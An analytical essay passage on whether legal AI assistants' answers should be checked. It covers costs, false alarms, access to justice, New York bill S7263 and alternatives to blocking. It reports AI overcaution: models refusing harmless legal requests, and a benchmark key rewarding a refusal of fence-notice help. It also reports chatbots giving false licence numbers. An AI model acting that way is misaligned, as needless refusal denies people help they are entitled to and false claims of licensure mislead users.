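Labels can also be false. In *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), Oliver Roberts, who teaches law at Washington University in St. Louis, calls for a law against chatbots that falsely claim to be licensed or reviewed by a professional.

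Developers can fool themselves in the same way as users. A developer who estimates the error rate from the checker's own verdicts counts every error the checker missed as a correct answer. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* calls a monitoring dashboard built on such estimates "blind". People can correct the estimate by grading a random sample of the answers that passed.

A trial could measure the effect of labels by giving lawyers the same drafts with and without them. If more errors remained in the labelled drafts after review, premise 3 would be false for the tool tested, regardless of its recall.

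### Premise 4: checking costs less than the harm it prevents

The computing cost is trivial. GANDR answered and audited a question for less than six cents on GPT-5.4. If wrong advice costs the tenant in Houston $1,700 (assuming a month's rent of $1,200, plus the $500 penalty), preventing one such mistake in about 28,000 answers would cover the full six cents per answer.

Staff time and delay are a much bigger burden. The Alaska Court System planned to spend three months on a chatbot for questions about probate, the court process for settling a dead person's estate, but the project took well over fifteen months, according to an NBC News report quoted in Slashdot's *What Happened When Alaska's Court System Tried Answering Questions*. Stacey Marz, the system's administrative director, said the answers had to be "100% accurate". The team tested the chatbot on 91 probate questions, according to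 a copy of the same report in the AI Incident Database. Even 91 correct answers would not show that the chatbot met Marz's standard, since its true error rate could still be about 3 percent.

Thomson Reuters recommends that organisations building such a chatbot set aside at least 30 percent of one employee's time for content and review, and 30 percent of another's for technical work. A small legal charity may not have that much staff time to spare.

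False alarms also take up lawyers' time. In a 20-citation brief with GPT-5.1's error rate, an agent with Claude Code's estimated false positive rate would wrongly flag about one citation, while an agent with GPT-5's rate would wrongly flag seven or eight. At 15 minutes each, checking those seven or eight would take almost two hours, though much of that time would not be wasted because the lawyer should be reading those cases anyway.

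False alarms become a bigger problem as models improve. If only 1 citation in 1,000 were false, a check that caught 80 percent of errors and had Claude Code's false positive rate would raise about 80 false alarms for each real error it found. Few lawyers would keep reading the flags. This seems to be the most likely way for better models to defeat the argument for checking. Errors would still occur, but too rarely to make existing checks worth lawyers' time.

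### The access-to-justice objection

The most important objection to premise 4 is that people who cannot afford a lawyer lose the most if checks make an assistant slower, more expensive or more likely to refuse. Law professor Glesner Fines cites a 2022 finding by the Legal Services Corporation, the largest single funder of civil legal aid in the United States, that the roughly fifty million low-income Americans get little or no legal help with 92 percent of their civil legal problems.

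Demetrios Karis, who teaches at Bentley University, compares withholding AI tools from people without lawyers to withholding life-saving medicine because of possible side effects. "Doing nothing is not a neutral choice," he argues, as quoted by Maya Markovich in *Scaling Justice*. Markovich, who directs the Justice Technology Association, adds that lawyers make mistakes, leaflets go out of date and friends give bad advice, so an assistant's accuracy should be compared with that of the help people would otherwise get. She also reports that general models now routinely outperform legal chatbots built at great expense a year or two ago. On that view, a tool held back for a year of testing may be outdated by the time the public can use it.

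Other supporters of wide access mainly oppose bans. The Minnesota State Bar Association's *A profession at the crossroads* (2024) mocks the idea of telling poor people that they "don't get the good tools" while lawyers use AI in Westlaw and Lexis. The National Center for State Courts' *Modernizing Unauthorized Practice of Law Regulations to Embrace AI-Driven Solutions* (2025) describes the states' differing licensing rules as a significant barrier to useful AI tools. *Unauthorized Help* (2024), a guest post on LawNext, argues that the US Constitution protects legal software as it protects self-help books. None of these arguments gives a developer a reason not to check an assistant's answers.

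There is good evidence that caution can deprive users of useful help. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) tested four small open models in English, French and German, and found that they refused more harmless requests when the prompt placed them in a legal setting. Developers may be rewarding such refusals by accident. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found a mistake in RewardBench, a set of answer pairs that developers use to test which answer in each pair a scoring model prefers. When the request was for help with a legal notice to a neighbour about a shared fence, the answer key ranked a refusal above an answer that offered a template and suggested seeing a lawyer.

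Whether blocking is worthwhile depends on how many correct answers it also blocks. Suppose 1,000 people ask a question, 100 of them would get a wrong answer, and a check blocks 80 of those answers. Those 80 people get no answer, and neither does anyone whose correct answer the check blocks by mistake.

| Right answers wrongly blocked | People who lose a right answer | Blocking does more good than harm if |
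|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | a wrong answer does more than about 1.6 times the harm of no answer |
| 40% | 360 | a wrong answer does more than 5.5 times the harm of no answer |

For the tenant in Houston, a wrong answer could cost $1,700, while no answer leaves the heater broken but the rent paid, so even the worse check might be worth using. For someone with an eviction hearing tomorrow, no answer may be as bad as a wrong one. In that case, even the check that blocks only 5 percent of right answers would do more harm than good.

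Licensing rules can also make a safer tool legally riskier. Upsolve, a nonprofit, offers software that helps people with low incomes prepare bankruptcy papers. Glesner Fines recounts that in 2022 a Maryland bankruptcy court found most of the software lawful, but held that it gave legal advice when it narrowed a user's options based on their circumstances. A jurisdiction filter that removes D.C. law from a Texan's answer does something similar. A cautious charity might leave the filter out to avoid breaking the rule, and its users would get worse answers.

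The objection is convincing against bans, long delays and checks that block many good answers, but much weaker against checks in general. Regulators test medicines before patients take them, so Karis's comparison supports testing as well as access. Above the Law's *Legal AI Could Bridge Access to Justice Gap, But Should It?* (2025) compares legal AI products to the voltage testers that hardware shops sell to people who will do their own wiring anyway, and a voltage tester is a safety check. Glesner Fines wants lawyers and technologists to build expert knowledge into the tools, and would relax licensing rules so that people without a law licence could help others use those tools.

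Several people who work on these tools also want standards. Claudia Johnson of Western Washington University asks what error rate is acceptable in a tool for vulnerable people and reminds organisations that they owe their users a duty of care. Tom Martin, whose company LawDroid built the Alaska chatbot, stresses the need for high-quality sources, particularly when an organisation accepts liability for the answers.

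A trial could settle much of this disagreement by giving some tenants a checked assistant and others an unchecked one, then tracking what happened to them. If the tenants with the checked assistant lost their homes or money at least as often as the others, premise 4 would be false for these tenants.

### Premise 5: whoever releases the assistant is well placed to check

OpenAI responded to Nippon Life by arguing that Dela Torre was responsible for the arguments she filed. Courts take a similar view of anyone who signs a document. Although users have a duty to check, the provider can check too. It already has the question, the answer and any retrieved documents, and it can build a check once for all its users. A tenant would have to find a checking tool, learn how to use it and perhaps pay for a database.

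The provider is less able to check whether the advice fits the user's situation, because it doesn't know whether the tenant has signed a release or missed a deadline unless it asks. Premise 5 is therefore strong for citations and quotations but weaker for advice about what to do.

More than one company may also count as "whoever releases the assistant". A bill before the New York Senate in March 2026, S7263, would let people sue over chatbot answers that would count as unlicensed practice if a person gave them. It would make the business that owns, operates or deploys the chatbot liable, but not a developer that only licenses the technology to that business, according to Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*. The business could not avoid liability by telling users that the chatbot is not human.

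State Senator Kristen Gonzalez, who is leading the bill, has pointed to chatbots that gave users false medical licence numbers. A committee of the state's lawyers backed the bill in the New York State Bar Association's *AI No. 1 Memo in Support S7263 A6545* (2026), citing chatbots' growing ability to give the kind of detailed advice professionals give. Artificial Lawyer's *New York’s Anti-AI Bill Looks Like Protectionism* (2026) suggests that the bill would protect lawyers from competition.

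Roberts predicts that providers would avoid liability by switching off legal features, which would hurt people without lawyers most. His prediction is plausible, because the bill as he describes it would punish even accurate advice. A rule that punished only false or unchecked advice would give providers a reason to check.

He also objects that the bill exempts developers, who often control a model's training and safety layers. That objection matters for errors and refusals that come from training, but it matters less for checking output after it is generated, because a business that licenses a model can run its own lookup on the text before showing it to a customer.

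Premise 5 would be false if users with a free, independent checker caught as many errors as a check built into the assistant, with no more effort. Free Law Project's tools are a step toward that, but users have to know they exist.

### Alternatives to blocking

When a check cannot confirm a claim, the provider has several options besides blocking the whole answer.

| Option | Best suited to | Main weakness |
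|---|---|---|
| Mark the claim as unverified | Lawyers and court staff | Many tenants cannot resolve the doubt |
| Link every claim to its source | Lawyers and legal-aid advisers | The source may be real but not apply |
| Fail closed and refer the user to a person | People about to take a step they cannot undo | Some users lose a correct answer |
| Restrict the tool to lawyers | Specialist drafting, such as appeals | The public turns to general chatbots |

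Marking claims as "unverified" suits lawyers because they can check them in a database within minutes. A tenant who sees that label beside the only sentence that answers their question knows to be careful but still doesn't know what to do.

A link works best if it opens the exact passage. An adviser at a legal-aid office could then read the statute in a minute and notice that it comes from another state. Members of the public can benefit if the source is short and plain, such as an official page on Texas's rule that tenants may not withhold rent. Linking them to a long opinion like *Javins* might only make a wrong answer more convincing.

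Failing closed makes most sense for actions that are hard to reverse, such as withholding rent, signing a release or dismissing a lawyer. The assistant could leave out only the doubtful claim. The tenant in Houston would still get a tenants' helpline number and a letter asking for repairs, but no unconfirmed advice about the rent. Many requests don't need this caution. JUSTICE found that people often ask chatbots to make a complaint more effective or less confrontational, and requiring a source for every sentence would get in the way.

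Restricting a tool to lawyers is reasonable when its output is useful only to someone who can check it. A general policy of doing so would probably fail, because people can already use general chatbots. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports that the AI drafting Stanford's researchers found in Santa Clara lawsuits is also happening in San Francisco. Above the Law warns that cracking down on specialist tools would leave the public with "the loudest, drunkest large language model at the bar".

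For the public, a narrower tool may be better than a restricted one. *When courts meet GenAI* (Butler, 2026) considers purpose-built court tools safer than general chatbots for people without lawyers, if the tools are tested extensively. Alaska's chatbot draws only on the court system's probate documents, so court staff could write test questions for much of what it covers. The Alaska Court System's *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)* page still includes the question "Should I double check what AVA tells me?"
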